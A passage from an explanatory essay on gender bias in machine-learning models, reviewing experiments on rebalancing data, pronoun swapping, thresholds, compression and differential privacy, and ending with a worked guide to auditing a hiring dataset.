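| Liver disease, logistic regression | 24.1 | 29.2 | 71.3% | 74.5% |
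| Liver disease, support vector machine | 2.6 | −4.6 | 79.4% | 83.3% |
| Liver disease, naive Bayes | 19.3 | 19.8 | 71.5% | 74.8% |
| Heart-failure deaths, random forest | 7.5 | 17.8 | 84.2% | 76.0% |
| Coronary disease, random forest | 11.7 | −7.7 | 85.7% | 87.7% |

Balancing helped women in the coronary data, where the share of missed cases fell from 25% to 5% for women and stayed at about 13% for men. In the heart-failure data, it made the results much worse for both. The share of deaths the model failed to predict rose from 36% to 85% for women and from 28% to 67% for men, which means it was predicting survival for nearly everyone.

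The way Straw and Wu balanced the liver data may explain why the gap often failed to close. In the original records, 65% of the women and 73% of the men had liver disease. By their counts, the balanced dataset had equal numbers of women and men, but only 31% of the women had the disease, compared with 54% of the men. Training on this data could make a model more likely than before to classify a woman as healthy. Larrazabal and colleagues avoided the problem by matching the number of cases of each disease as well as the number of patients.

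The higher accuracy in the liver experiments is also hard to interpret. Straw and Wu seem to have divided the balanced dataset into training and test patients after adding the synthetic records. Some test patients would then be artificial and closely resemble patients in the training data, which makes the test easier. Straw and colleagues point out that synthetic records contain no new information about women. The records only give more weight to the few women already in the data.

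### Gaps that more women's records may not close

Predicting some diseases in women seems to require data that nobody has recorded. In *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease*, training separate models for women and men made predictions of fatty liver disease more accurate for men, but predictions for women remained poor. If the men's records had been causing the poor predictions for women, a model trained only on women should have helped. The researchers suggest that datasets have left out risk factors specific to women, such as reproductive history and hormonal changes. According to Chen and colleagues' theory, developers can reduce this kind of error only by measuring new variables.

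*Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* gives a more encouraging result for liver cancer. A model trained on men had an AUC of 0.927 for men and 0.834 for women. A model trained on women also did worse on men, and training on both sexes gave better results than training on either alone. These records did contain what a model needed to predict the disease in both sexes, and leaving one sex out caused much of the drop in performance.

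A model trained on equal numbers of women and men can also work better for women. Raumanns and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingenberg and colleagues in which a network trained on such a balanced set of brain scans was markedly better at detecting Alzheimer's disease in women than in men.

The choice of measure can hide a gap too. Most of the imaging experiments report AUC, which ignores the decision threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared both AUC and false positive rates in chest X-ray models, without retraining them on different data mixes. In images from one hospital, none of 117 models had a significant sex gap in AUC, but 93 had one in the false positive rate when the same threshold applied to everyone. Balancing the training data until the AUCs match could therefore still leave one sex with more false positives.

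The same study found no significant sex gap of either kind in the NIH images, although Weng and colleagues had found a clear one for pneumothorax. The two teams used different models and selected images differently, so the size of the gap depends on how it is measured, even in a single public dataset.

### A balanced collection of faces

Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that a lack of suitable photographs caused the errors that *Gender Shades* found in gender classifiers, which makes these programs a natural candidate for rebalancing. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) first audited five public collections of faces and gave each two scores. The first is the share of expected age, gender and race categories that appear in the collection at all. The second is the size of the smallest combined group, such as Indian women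 in their sixties, divided by the size of the largest.

UTKFace and FairFace came out best, though both lacked certain age groups. Bahiru and colleagues built a third collection, BalancedFace, by combining images from these two and filling the gaps from other sources. They aimed for equal shares across 189 combinations of age, race and gender. They then trained the same type of network on each of the three collections.

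| Share of faces classified correctly (women / men) | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 83.0% / 80.1% | 79.2% / 74.7% | 78.5% / 76.0% |
| Black | 55.0% / 92.5% | 65.0% / 75.8% | 72.1% / 73.5% |
| East Asian | 88.2% / 70.1% | 84.5% / 68.2% | 81.0% / 74.1% |
| Indian | 76.0% / 89.0% | 75.5% / 76.1% | 77.3% / 78.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 86.5% / 65.0% | 80.7% / 70.3% | 79.0% / 71.5% |

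According to the paper's abstract, the models trained on UTKFace and FairFace misclassified women more often than men. The detailed results support this only for Black and Indian people, and for Indian people the gap with FairFace is tiny. Among white, East Asian and Southeast Asian people, the models misclassified men more often.

Training on BalancedFace instead of FairFace reduced most of these gaps. For Black people, the difference between women and men shrank from 10.8 percentage points to 1.4. The difference between the best and worst results for women of different races fell from 19.5 points to 8.9.

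Age-related errors were harder to reduce. When trained on FairFace, the model correctly classified the gender of 57.9% of women in their sixties and 88.4% of men that age. Training on BalancedFace changed these figures to 63.2% and 85.5%, which still leaves a gap of 22 points. Among children aged three to nine, the model misclassified boys more often than girls, and even with BalancedFace it was correct for only 54.8% of boys. The models may be treating signs of age as evidence that a face is male. Training on equal numbers of old women and old men should weaken that association, but it evidently didn't remove it.

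Bahiru and colleagues seem to have tested each model on photographs held back from its own collection, so some of the differences in results between collections may reflect how difficult the test photographs were. Testing all three models on the same photographs would give a clearer answer.

### Swapping pronouns in a language model's text

Researchers can change a language model's training data by editing the text. In 2023, Stella Biderman and colleagues swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in the training of Pythia, a family of open language models, to see how this affected gender bias. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a general method and applied it to two versions of OLMo 2, with about one billion and seven billion parameters. OLMo 2's developers had published both its training text and its checkpoints, copies of the model saved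 during training.

Nadkarni and colleagues first chose questions on which the model was biased. They used WinoBias, a standard test with 783 pairs of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model has to identify which person the pronoun refers to. The sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun's gender, so one fits the stereotype for the job and the other goes against it. The researchers selected the pairs that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't, and handled stereotypically male and female jobs separately.

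Next, they took the portion of training text used just before a particular checkpoint and searched it for documents that mention those jobs. For stereotypically male jobs, they changed every masculine pronoun in these documents to a feminine one, and for stereotypically female jobs they did the reverse. They used grammar-analysis software to determine whether "his" should become "her" or "hers". The edits affected 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents in that portion, but less than 1% of the text.

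They then went back to the earlier checkpoint and repeated that stretch of training with the edited text, keeping the document order and training settings the same. They did this three times. They also repeated it with the original text, because even identical runs gave slightly different models. They then compared how much more accurate each model was on sentences that fit the stereotype than on sentences that didn't.

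The difference shrank in both models and for both kinds of job, and it shrank more in the smaller model, which was more biased to begin with. This is direct evidence that the pronouns in a model's training text affect its stereotypes about jobs. Models tend to do better on a second attempt at questions chosen because they did badly on them, and the repeated runs on the original, unedited text show how much of the improvement comes from that.

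The experiment altered only a short stretch early in training, 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would last through the rest of training on ordinary text. For the larger model, the result also depends on just 29 pairs for male jobs and 18 for female ones.

The edits were also crude. The search didn't check whether a pronoun referred to the person with the job, so in a document that mentioned an engineer and his father, the father could become "she". Every gendered pronoun in the edited documents went against the stereotype, which skewed the text the opposite way instead of balancing it. That makes sense in an experiment designed to detect an effect, but a developer who wanted neutral text would swap only some of the pronouns.

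Some bias remained, which suggests that the pronouns in that stretch of text were not its only source. Nadkarni and colleagues found something similar for facts. After they removed the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", the models still answered far more questions correctly than they would have by always giving the most common answer. The models may have learned the remaining facts from earlier text or pieced them together from several documents. If stereotypes work the same way, counting how often "engineer" and "he" appear together will show only part of what a model learns about engineers.

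### What the repairs cost

Adding real examples of the missing group has the best record. In chest X-rays, Larrazabal and colleagues found no significant difference in performance on men between a model trained on equal numbers of women and men and one trained only on men, even though the balanced training set had half as many images of men. The result was the same for women. Unlike the earlier model that predicts a single number for everyone, a modern network is flexible enough to learn from both groups. For skin lesions, Raumanns and colleagues found that training on both sexes reduced performance slightly, as each sex got its best results from a model trained on that sex alone.

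Training on BalancedFace gave slightly lower overall accuracy than training on the collections it came from. Compared with FairFace, results improved for Black and Indian women but worsened for white, East Asian and Southeast Asian women. Results became more equal partly because they worsened for the women who had previously had the best ones. Bahiru and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable and argue that the earlier accuracy depended heavily on groups with many photographs. Someone who wants the fewest errors overall could reasonably disagree.

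Adding synthetic patients is the riskiest repair. With the same method and type of model, overall accuracy rose by about two percentage points in the coronary data but fell by eight in the heart-failure data. Developers who add synthetic patients should check missed cases and false alarms for each sex on real patients before relying on the result, because equal numbers of each sex in the training data don't guarantee fairness or accuracy.

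It is still unknown whether swapping pronouns makes models worse at other tasks. Nadkarni and colleagues measured how the edits changed gender bias, but did not test for this. Changing less than 1% of the text may do little harm. But indiscriminate swapping also introduces false statements about real people, and a model trained on enough of them might learn some as facts.

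## Experiments that change the model's settings

Researchers can also keep the data fixed and change one of the model's settings. If the gap between women and men then changes, the data alone can't explain the gap. In 2020 two well-known AI researchers argued publicly over how much settings matter.

### The dispute over whether bias is only a data problem

The argument began with PULSE, a Duke University program that turns a blurry picture of a face into a sharp one. When someone gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, commented on Twitter that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He reasoned that the program had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same program trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*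 and then co-led Google's work on AI ethics, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The online magazine The Gradient collected the messages.

LeCun answered that he hadn't meant data was the only cause, and listed four others: the inputs, the model's design, the training objective, and the way people use the system. But he thought data had become the main one, because engineers used to design a model's inputs by hand and could build in their own assumptions, whereas modern networks learn from raw pixels. He argued that choosing one standard type of network over another doesn't favour any kind of person. He recommended training on equal numbers of examples from each category.

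One critic replied that balancing the examples is itself a choice about the algorithm. Another, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, argued that even a model trained on the whole American population would produce different faces depending on the error measure. Training on average error would make almost everyone look white, he wrote, while training on median error might make more people look Black. The earlier example of a model that predicts a single number supports his claim that the error measure matters, but not his claim about the median, because the measure that targets the median ignored the minority completely.

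Gebru's objection went beyond model settings, and experiments on a model can't settle all of it. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, an article openly critical of LeCun, quotes her saying in a tutorial that fairness is about society as well as datasets and mathematics.

*Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021), published a year later, makes the fullest case that settings matter. Hooker argues that to repair a dataset, developers must know in advance which groups the model will treat badly and must label those groups and every proxy for them, but that they can rarely do either. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so developers who make a model smaller or more private may not notice which groups it treats worse as a result. She compares this trade-off to building a house with a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room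 leaves fewer bricks for the other rooms. Networks also tend to learn rare and difficult examples late, so stopping training early can hurt some groups more than others.

Most of Hooker's evidence concerns groups that are rare in the data. LeCun could accept all of it and still say that the problem starts with the data. In practice, they disagree about which repair is easier. Hooker thinks changing the model is often more feasible than collecting complete labels, but whether it is depends on how much each setting changes the gap between groups.

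### Two ways of representing a voice

The largest of these experiments on gender concerns programs that detect audio deepfakes, which are computer-made speech that imitates a person. A detector scores each recording and flags it as fake if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms about real voices but increases missed fakes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the rate of missed fakes. For example, a detector that flags 3% of real recordings and misses 3% of fakes at some threshold has an equal error rate of 3%.

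In *What You Train Is What You Get*, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) trained 384 fake-speech detectors, each for one of 32 methods of faking speech. All the detectors had the same network design, but they received one of two inputs. Some received a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. The others received the output of WavLM-Base+, a speech model already trained on 94,000 hours of audio, which describes each moment with 768 numbers. The researchers trained the WavLM detectors on nine mixes of women's and men's recordings and the spectrogram detectors on three.

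| Training recordings | Input | Women's equal error rate | Men's equal error rate | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | Spectrogram | 0.13% | 0.77% | 0.64 |
| Women only | WavLM | 2.78% | 4.69% | 1.92 |
| Men only | Spectrogram | 0.67% | 0.32% | 0.62 |
| Men only | WavLM | 5.06% | 2.78% | 2.28 |
| Both | Spectrogram | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.06 |
| Both | WavLM | 2.23% | 2.18% | 0.27 |

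(The last column averages the size of the gap over the 32 methods, whichever gender did worse, so it can exceed the difference between the two error rates.)

On the same recordings, switching the input from spectrograms to WavLM made the gaps 3.0 to 4.3 times larger in percentage points. But the WavLM detectors also made many more errors on everyone, and the relative gap after women-only training was larger with spectrograms. After that training, men's error rate was 5.8 times women's with spectrograms, compared with 1.7 times with WavLM.

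Fursule and colleagues conclude that balanced training leaves the bias of WavLM detectors "largely intact". Their results don't support this for fakes made with the method a detector was trained on, where training on both genders cut the WavLM gender gap by 86% to 88%, almost as much as the 90% cut for detectors that use spectrograms. There is more support for the conclusion on unfamiliar methods, where moving from women-only to balanced training cut the WavLM gap only from 1.59 to 1.49 points, compared with a fall from 0.94 to 0.21 for spectrograms. However, every detector's average error rate on unfamiliar methods was above 30%, so none would be much use there.

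The researchers suspect that WavLM learned to distinguish women's voices from men's in its earlier training and that balanced recordings don't erase this. LeCun made a similar point in 2020, noting that reusing a model also carries over its biases. But the experiment doesn't show that WavLM's training data was skewed, because any model that describes voices well will capture pitch, which differs on average between women and men.

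The gender mix of the training recordings also mattered. The WavLM detectors did worse on the gender with fewer training recordings for 31 of the 32 methods, whether that gender was women or men. The average gap was 1.94 points when the training set had all of the women's recordings and a quarter of the men's, 1.04 with half of the men's, and 0.44 with three quarters. Differences in training mix may explain why earlier studies disagreed about which gender such detectors serve worse. The pattern was less reliable for unfamiliar methods, where two of the three mostly female mixes produced detectors that did worse on women.

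Another weakness is that the same people probably speak in both the training and the test recordings, because the researchers split the data by recording, not by speaker. A detector trained only on women may have been trained on the voices of women in the test, but not on those of any of the men. Some of the men's disadvantage could therefore come from the absence of their individual voices from the training data and have little to do with gender. Fursule and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but could not measure it without speaker identities.

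### What moving the threshold can repair

The same researchers tried six ways of setting the threshold, five of which gave women and men separate thresholds. One used the correct answers for the test data, which no real operator would have. The average gap in equal error rate was 1.317 points with all six methods.

The equal error rate could not have changed with the operator's choice of threshold, because it is always calculated at the threshold that makes a group's two error rates equal. The constant figure still reflects a real limit, which a hypothetical detector can illustrate.

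| Threshold | Women: false alarms / misses | Men: false alarms / misses |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6% / 1% | 10% / 2% |
| 50 | 3% / 3% | 5% / 5% |
| 60 | 1% / 6% | 3% / 8% |

Plotting one error rate against the other for every possible threshold gives an error curve for each group. Changing the threshold moves the detector to a different point on the curve, or a different row of the table. If the operator sets the threshold at 50 for women and 60 for men, the false alarm rate is 3% for both, but the detector misses 8% of fake male voices and 3% of fake female voices. No threshold gives men 3% on both measures, because the detector is worse at telling real male voices from fake male voices than it is at telling real female voices from fake female ones. Developers need different training or inputs to change the curve itself.

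The real detectors showed this trade-off. After women-only training with WavLM, a single threshold gave false alarm rates of 2.6% for women and 4.9% for men. Separate thresholds brought both rates to about 3.8% but widened the gap in the share of fakes caught from 1.5 to 3.8 percentage points, again to men's disadvantage.

Thresholds can still be worth adjusting. A company that uses voices for customer logins might care most about not locking out real customers, and separate thresholds for each gender can nearly equalise that error. But the system must then know or guess each speaker's gender, and the thresholds may stop working when conditions change. When Fursule and colleagues applied thresholds set for one method of faking voices to the others, false alarm rates rose above 70%.

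Some gaps come almost entirely from the threshold, as with the bias amplification that Wang and Russakovsky measured. If women and men have the same error curve but a shared threshold puts them at different points on it, separate thresholds can close the gap without changing either group's curve. Developers can therefore compare the curves to find out whether they need to retrain the model.

### Compression

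Developers compress models to save memory or run them on phones. Pruning removes the weights closest to zero, and quantization stores each weight with less precision. Either method can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged while shifting errors between groups.

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested the effects of compression on networks that detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men 0.85%. The researchers trained 30 networks at each level of compression to separate these effects from chance differences between training runs. Removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%.

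| Share of people misclassified | Men, before pruning | Men, after | Women, before pruning | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond people labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond people the network missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| Everyone | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.91% |

(The paper gives the changes as percentages of the original rates. The "after" figures follow from those.)

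Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the rate of wrongly labelling people blond rose by about 50% for men and 6% for women. They attribute this to the rarity of blond men, arguing that pruning lowers accuracy on rare cases while preserving it on common ones. That doesn't fit the first row well, because a network that had become worse at recognising blond men should label fewer men blond. It doesn't fit the second row either, where the rate of missed blond hair rose by 40% for women, who supplied most of the blond examples, and by 8% for men. However, the network already missed most blond men before pruning, so their rate had less room to rise.

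Whether pruning widened the gender gap depends on how one measures it. In percentage points, the gap narrowed slightly in the first two rows and widened in the third. The experiment is good evidence that a small loss of accuracy can hide uneven changes in errors, but weaker evidence that the rarer gender always loses more.

Quantization to 8 bits, a milder form of compression, changed the networks' usual answer for about 400 images, compared with 5,057 for 95% pruning. Even the uncompressed networks got only about half of such images right. Hooker and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors inspect the images on which compressed and uncompressed networks disagree. This would direct attention to difficult cases without requiring gender labels, which are often missing. But it requires trained models, so it can't replace an audit before training.

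A later study of pruning, *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), used the same celebrity photographs. It also used relatively long training runs because they gave higher accuracy and lower measured bias, which fits Hooker's point about stopping too early. Both studies concern images, so they don't show what compression does to a language model's choice of pronouns or its ranking of résumés.

### Privacy

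Some developers train models with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one record can influence the finished model. This makes it harder to extract information about a particular person from the model. In each round of training, the program computes a gradient for every example, meaning the direction and size of the change to the weights that would reduce the error on that example. It then shrinks any gradient above a chosen limit, a step called clipping:

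clipped gradient = g × min(1, S / |g|)

Here g is the gradient, |g| is its size, and S is the limit. The program sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to S, and adjusts the weights.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed how differential privacy can reduce accuracy more for small groups. They trained networks to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. A network trained without differential privacy read 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s correctly. With differential privacy, accuracy fell to 77% for the 8s and 98% for the 2s.

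Clipping contributes because a network makes larger errors on examples it has rarely seen, and larger errors produce larger gradients. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient size was 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits. If individual gradients had these sizes and the limit were 1, clipping would remove eleven twelfths of the gradient for an 8 and less than two thirds for a common digit.

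The noise makes the problem worse. Each round used 256 images, with only two or three 8s but an average of about 28 of each other digit. With each image's gradient clipped to a maximum size of 1, the 8s could together contribute a gradient of size 3 at most, while another digit could contribute up to about 28. The noise is the same size for every digit, so it can obscure the 8s' contribution far more easily. With clipping but no noise, the network still reached 93% accuracy on the 8s, which suggests that the combination of clipping and noise caused most of the drop in accuracy.

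The evidence about gender is less direct. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained a program to classify faces as women or men, but the small group in that experiment was 500 darker-skinned people, balanced by gender, among 30,000 faces. Private training reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned ones. When the researchers tested age classification on 72 groups defined by age, gender and skin colour, the private model tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups.

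The 8s made up less than 1% of the dataset. Women are rarely that scarce, though a combined group such as older darker-skinned women easily could be. The results therefore provide little evidence about a dataset that is 30% women. Factors other than a group's size also matter. In an experiment with wildlife photographs, the private model classified reptiles well even though they were relatively rare.

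Later work tried to reduce the unequal loss of accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) adjusts the contribution of each group's examples according to how much clipping distorts it. This helped, but developers can do it only if they know which group each example belongs to. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) reports that fairness doesn't steadily improve or worsen as privacy increases, and that a lower clipping limit can delay the harm from noise, because the noise is proportional to the limit. Clipping therefore weakens a small group's examples, but it also lets the developer add less noise for the same level of privacy.

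### Model size and chance

Models of different sizes in one family can have very different gender preferences. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models sentences such as "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair", with no other information about the person. For each of 60 jobs, they recorded which of "he", "she" and "they" had the highest probability.

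In a second test, an opening sentence gave the worker's pronoun, and some versions then added a sentence about another person with a different pronoun. The model had to use the worker's pronoun again. The last two columns of this table show how often the four OLMo 2 models used the correct pronoun when the extra sentence was included.

| OLMo 2 model | Default pronoun for the 60 jobs | Correct when the worker is "he" | Correct when the worker is "she" |
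|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | "He" for all | 62.5% | 61.9% |
| 7 billion | "She" for all but five | 98.8% | 33.3% |
| 13 billion | Mostly "he", sometimes "they" | 82.7% | 79.8% |
| 32 billion | "He" for nearly all | 41.7% | 45.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model defaulted to "he" for five jobs: carpenter, electrician, mechanic, paramedic and plumber. The differences between model sizes look large partly because the researchers recorded only the most probable pronoun, not how close the other pronouns were in probability.

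The two tests can also give opposite results. The 7-billion-parameter model defaulted to "she" for an engineer or a surgeon, which alone would suggest that it favours women. In the second test, however, it made far more errors about women, using "she" correctly only a third of the time when another person was mentioned in between. Trinley and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on job stereotypes and on the most recently mentioned pronoun.

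These results don't isolate the effect of size. Trinley and colleagues don't say whether the four models were trained on the same text, and the models' version labels run from November 2024 to April 2025. Post-training may have differed as well. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models share a November 2024 label and still have different defaults, but the shared label doesn't establish that their data was identical. Other model families showed no common trend. The smaller Llama model mostly used "he" or "she" depending on the job, while the larger one used "they" for most jobs. To measure the effect of size, researchers would need to train several sizes on the same text in the same way and repeat each run.

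Experiments need to be repeated because chance alone can change a model, as in the experiments on training data. Much of this variation comes from the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Fursule and colleagues trained one detector for each combination of method, input and mix, so the seed could explain a gap in a single detector. It is a much less plausible explanation for the consistent pattern across 31 of 32 methods.

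Chance becomes a bigger problem when developers train many models and keep the one they like best. VentureBeat's *Study suggests that AI model selection might introduce bias* describes research that found this selection is another way bias can enter, because people must judge which measures matter. A developer who selects for accuracy may overlook a wide gender gap. Selecting for a small gap may also mislead, because the gap may be small by chance.

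Suppose a hiring model truly accepts 80% of qualified women and 80% of qualified men, and the developer tests it on 100 of each. In about four tests out of ten, the measured acceptance rates will differ by at least five percentage points by chance. Chance can also make a real gap look smaller or disappear, so a developer who compares 20 versions and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap should test that version again on new people.

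### Which settings create a gap and which enlarge one

A setting creates a gap if the gap could arise even when the data represents women and men equally well. Thresholds can create such a gap, most obviously when an operator sets different thresholds for two groups with identical scores. The random seed can too, though nothing suggests that it consistently favours one gender. WavLM is a borderline case. Fursule and colleagues still counted the detectors for 20 of the 32 methods as biased after training on both genders, but the cause may be WavLM's earlier training data. The effect of model size is unknown.

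Pruning and differential privacy seem mainly to enlarge existing differences, because they do most harm to examples that are rare or hard to learn. An auditor could often find the rare examples before training. As with skin type in Adience, the auditor would have to count combinations, here of gender and hair colour, to notice that the celebrity photographs include few blond men. The auditor could then advise developers to check that group again after compression. But the count would not have predicted that the largest relative rise in missed blond hair would be among women.

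A dataset audit cannot detect an unlucky random seed or a badly placed threshold. An audit of the deepfake recordings would not have revealed the problem with WavLM either, because those recordings included similar numbers of women's and men's voices. To look for a cause in data, the auditor would have had to examine the 94,000 hours of speech used to train WavLM.

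## How a dataset is audited, step by step

Published audits differ in detail, but most consist of counting, comparing groups and checking samples by hand. Suppose a company wants to train a résumé-screening model on 10,000 past applications, 8,000 from men and 2,000 from women. Its recruiters shortlisted 1,600 of the men (20%) and 240 of the women (12%), an overall rate of 18.4%. The women's selection rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% threshold used in US hiring guidelines to flag possible discrimination.

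### The intended use

The auditor first writes down what the model will decide and for whom, because a dataset can suit one use and not another. For example, if women make up a fifth of the people in a company's hiring data, the data matches the applicants for its programming jobs, a fifth of whom are women, but not the applicants for its sales jobs, half of whom are women. The company might also compare its data with everyone qualified for the job, since its past advertising may have put women off applying.

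The user of an auditing tool has to decide which patterns in a dataset are problems, because software can't set that standard. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that searches image collections for unusual patterns and leaves this decision to the user. In one collection, for example, safari pictures were slightly under-represented among photos from the United States, which hardly needs correcting.

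### Where the gender labels come from

The auditor next needs to know which records belong to women and which to men. There are four common sources.

| Source | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | How people describe themselves | Expensive, and missing from most existing datasets |
| Annotators | How a person looks to a stranger | Annotators guess from context when unsure |
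| Classifiers | A program's guess from a face or name | Error rates can differ between groups |
| Pronouns and other gendered words | How a writer referred to someone | Leaves out people whom nobody described that way |

Self-report is the only one of these that records how people identify, but collecting it takes a lot of work. Sony AI paid people in many countries to submit pictures and state their pronouns, age and ancestry for FHIBE, a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people for testing image software. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that 296 annotators and 184 quality checkers took part. Sony can't verify the stated pronouns and ages, so it accepts them as given.

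Even Sony's collection has gaps. Participants had to pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China and four US states could not take part. Sony wanted roughly equal numbers of people in each of 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too few older people.

Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) says the dataset's photographs exposed models that misgendered people because of their hairstyles. Auditors could easily miss that error if annotators had guessed the gender labels from appearance, because an annotator may make the same mistake as the model.

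Annotators seem to guess "man" when they are unsure. Wang and colleagues looked at pictures in which the person was tiny or software could not detect a face, so the person's gender was probably hard to tell. The existing label was "male" for 77% of these pictures in COCO and 69% in OpenImages, two widely used image collections. Male labels outnumbered female ones by 4.5 to 1 in outdoor transport scenes, but only by 1.2 to 1 in shopping and dining scenes. Some of these people surely were men, and viewers can often tell the gender of someone whose face the software missed, so the percentages overstate how often annotators guessed "man".

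The COCO gender labels come from captions. A picture counts as male if at least one caption mentions a man and none mentions a woman, and it counts as female if the reverse is true.

Classifiers are cheaper, but they can disagree even about how many people are in a dataset's pictures. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) audited the most widely used part of ImageNet, a collection central to the rise of modern image recognition. One program found 132,201 people in the training pictures, and another found 97,678. The second program classified about 27% of the people it found as women. Prabhu and Birhane used these programs only to show how such an audit could work, and consider guessing gender from appearance scientifically flawed.

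In text, an auditor can count pronouns or look up the people named. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, matched names on web pages with Wikidata, a public database that lists the gender of many well-known people. Women received about 21% of the matched mentions. This method leaves out everyone who isn't in the database, which contains more men than women.

### How labelling errors change the numbers

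Suppose the company never recorded gender, and a program guesses it from first names with 95% accuracy for both women and men. It labels 1,900 of the 2,000 women correctly but also labels 400 of the 8,000 men as women. The audit reports 2,300 women, or 23% of applicants instead of 20%. The count is too high because there are four times as many men as women, so the same 5% error rate mislabels more men.

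These errors also make the gap in shortlisting look smaller than it is. The 2,300 people counted as women include 400 men, and men were more likely to be shortlisted. If the errors are unrelated to the recruiters' decisions, the measured rates are 13.4% for women and 19.9% for men, a ratio of 0.67 instead of the true 0.60.

An auditor who knows the error rates can correct the count:

true share = (measured share − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = (0.23 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.20

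Here 0.05 is the share of men the program labels as women, and 0.95 is the share of women it labels correctly. The company could estimate both by asking a few hundred applicants for their gender. A published accuracy figure may not hold for the company's own applicants.

Errors that depend on context can be more harmful because they can create a gap where none exists. If annotators label every unclear figure on a sports field as a man, the audit will find that men dominate sports fields even if they don't. A correction based on a single overall error rate cannot fix this.

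### Counting who is in the data

Counting by gender alone can hide small groups, as Adience's shortage of darker-skinned faces showed. The auditor should also count women and men by age, race and any other trait that matters for how the data will be used. Suppose only 60 of the company's 2,000 female applicants were over 50, and recruiters shortlisted seven of them. That is 12%, the same as for women overall, but with so few people the underlying rate could plausibly be from 6% to 22%. The auditor can't tell whether older women did worse than younger women, or even than men.

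Averages can also reveal an imbalance. Prabhu and Birhane estimated that the men pictured in ImageNet were 33 years old on average and the women 26. Adding pictures of women from the same sources would probably bring the numbers of men and women closer but leave older women scarce.

The auditor should count people as well as records, since one person may appear in many records, as some patients do in the NIH chest X-ray dataset. Duplicates cause a similar problem in web collections. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, consists of duplicates.

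Datasets often lack the columns an audit needs. *The Gender Data Foundations of Responsible and Equitable AI* (Springer and Fu, 2025), a report for the research organisation Data2X, says that many datasets on gender don't have enough information on education, income and location. It also reports that only 30% of countries published gender-relevant data as of 2023, and that nearly half of those datasets didn't separate women from men.

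### Comparing the labels

The company's labels are the recruiters' decisions. With this many applicants, chance can't explain a gap between 20% and 12%, but differences in qualifications might. The auditor therefore compares women and men with similar qualifications. This table shows two situations that would produce the same overall rates.

| Shortlisted | Men | Women, if experience explains the gap | Women, if it doesn't |
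|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more years' experience | 1,200 of 4,000 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |
| Less experience | 400 of 4,000 (10%) | 180 of 1,800 (10%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Everyone | 1,600 of 8,000 (20%) | 240 of 2,000 (12%) | 240 of 2,000 (12%) |

In the first situation, recruiters treated women and men with the same experience alike, and women did worse overall because fewer of them had long experience. In the second, women had as much experience as men but were only 0.6 times as likely to make the shortlist.

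Neither result shows whether the labels are fair. If long experience hardly matters for the job, the recruiters' preference for it put women at a disadvantage for no good reason. In the second situation, women and men might differ in some other relevant qualification, so the auditor should match on several. But each extra qualification leaves fewer comparable people, and some qualifications shouldn't be used. For example, matching applicants on a former manager's rating would hide any prejudice in the rating.

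### Measuring associations

A résumé has thousands of words, and auditors need a quick way to find those that go along with good or bad outcomes. A common measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(a, b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a) is the share of records that contain a, P(b) is the share that contain b, P(a, b) is the share that contain both, and ln is the natural logarithm. A PMI of zero means that a and b occur together as often as expected by chance. A positive value means they occur together more often than that, and a negative value means less often.

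Suppose 300 of the 10,000 résumés contain the word "women's", and recruiters shortlisted 30 of those. Then

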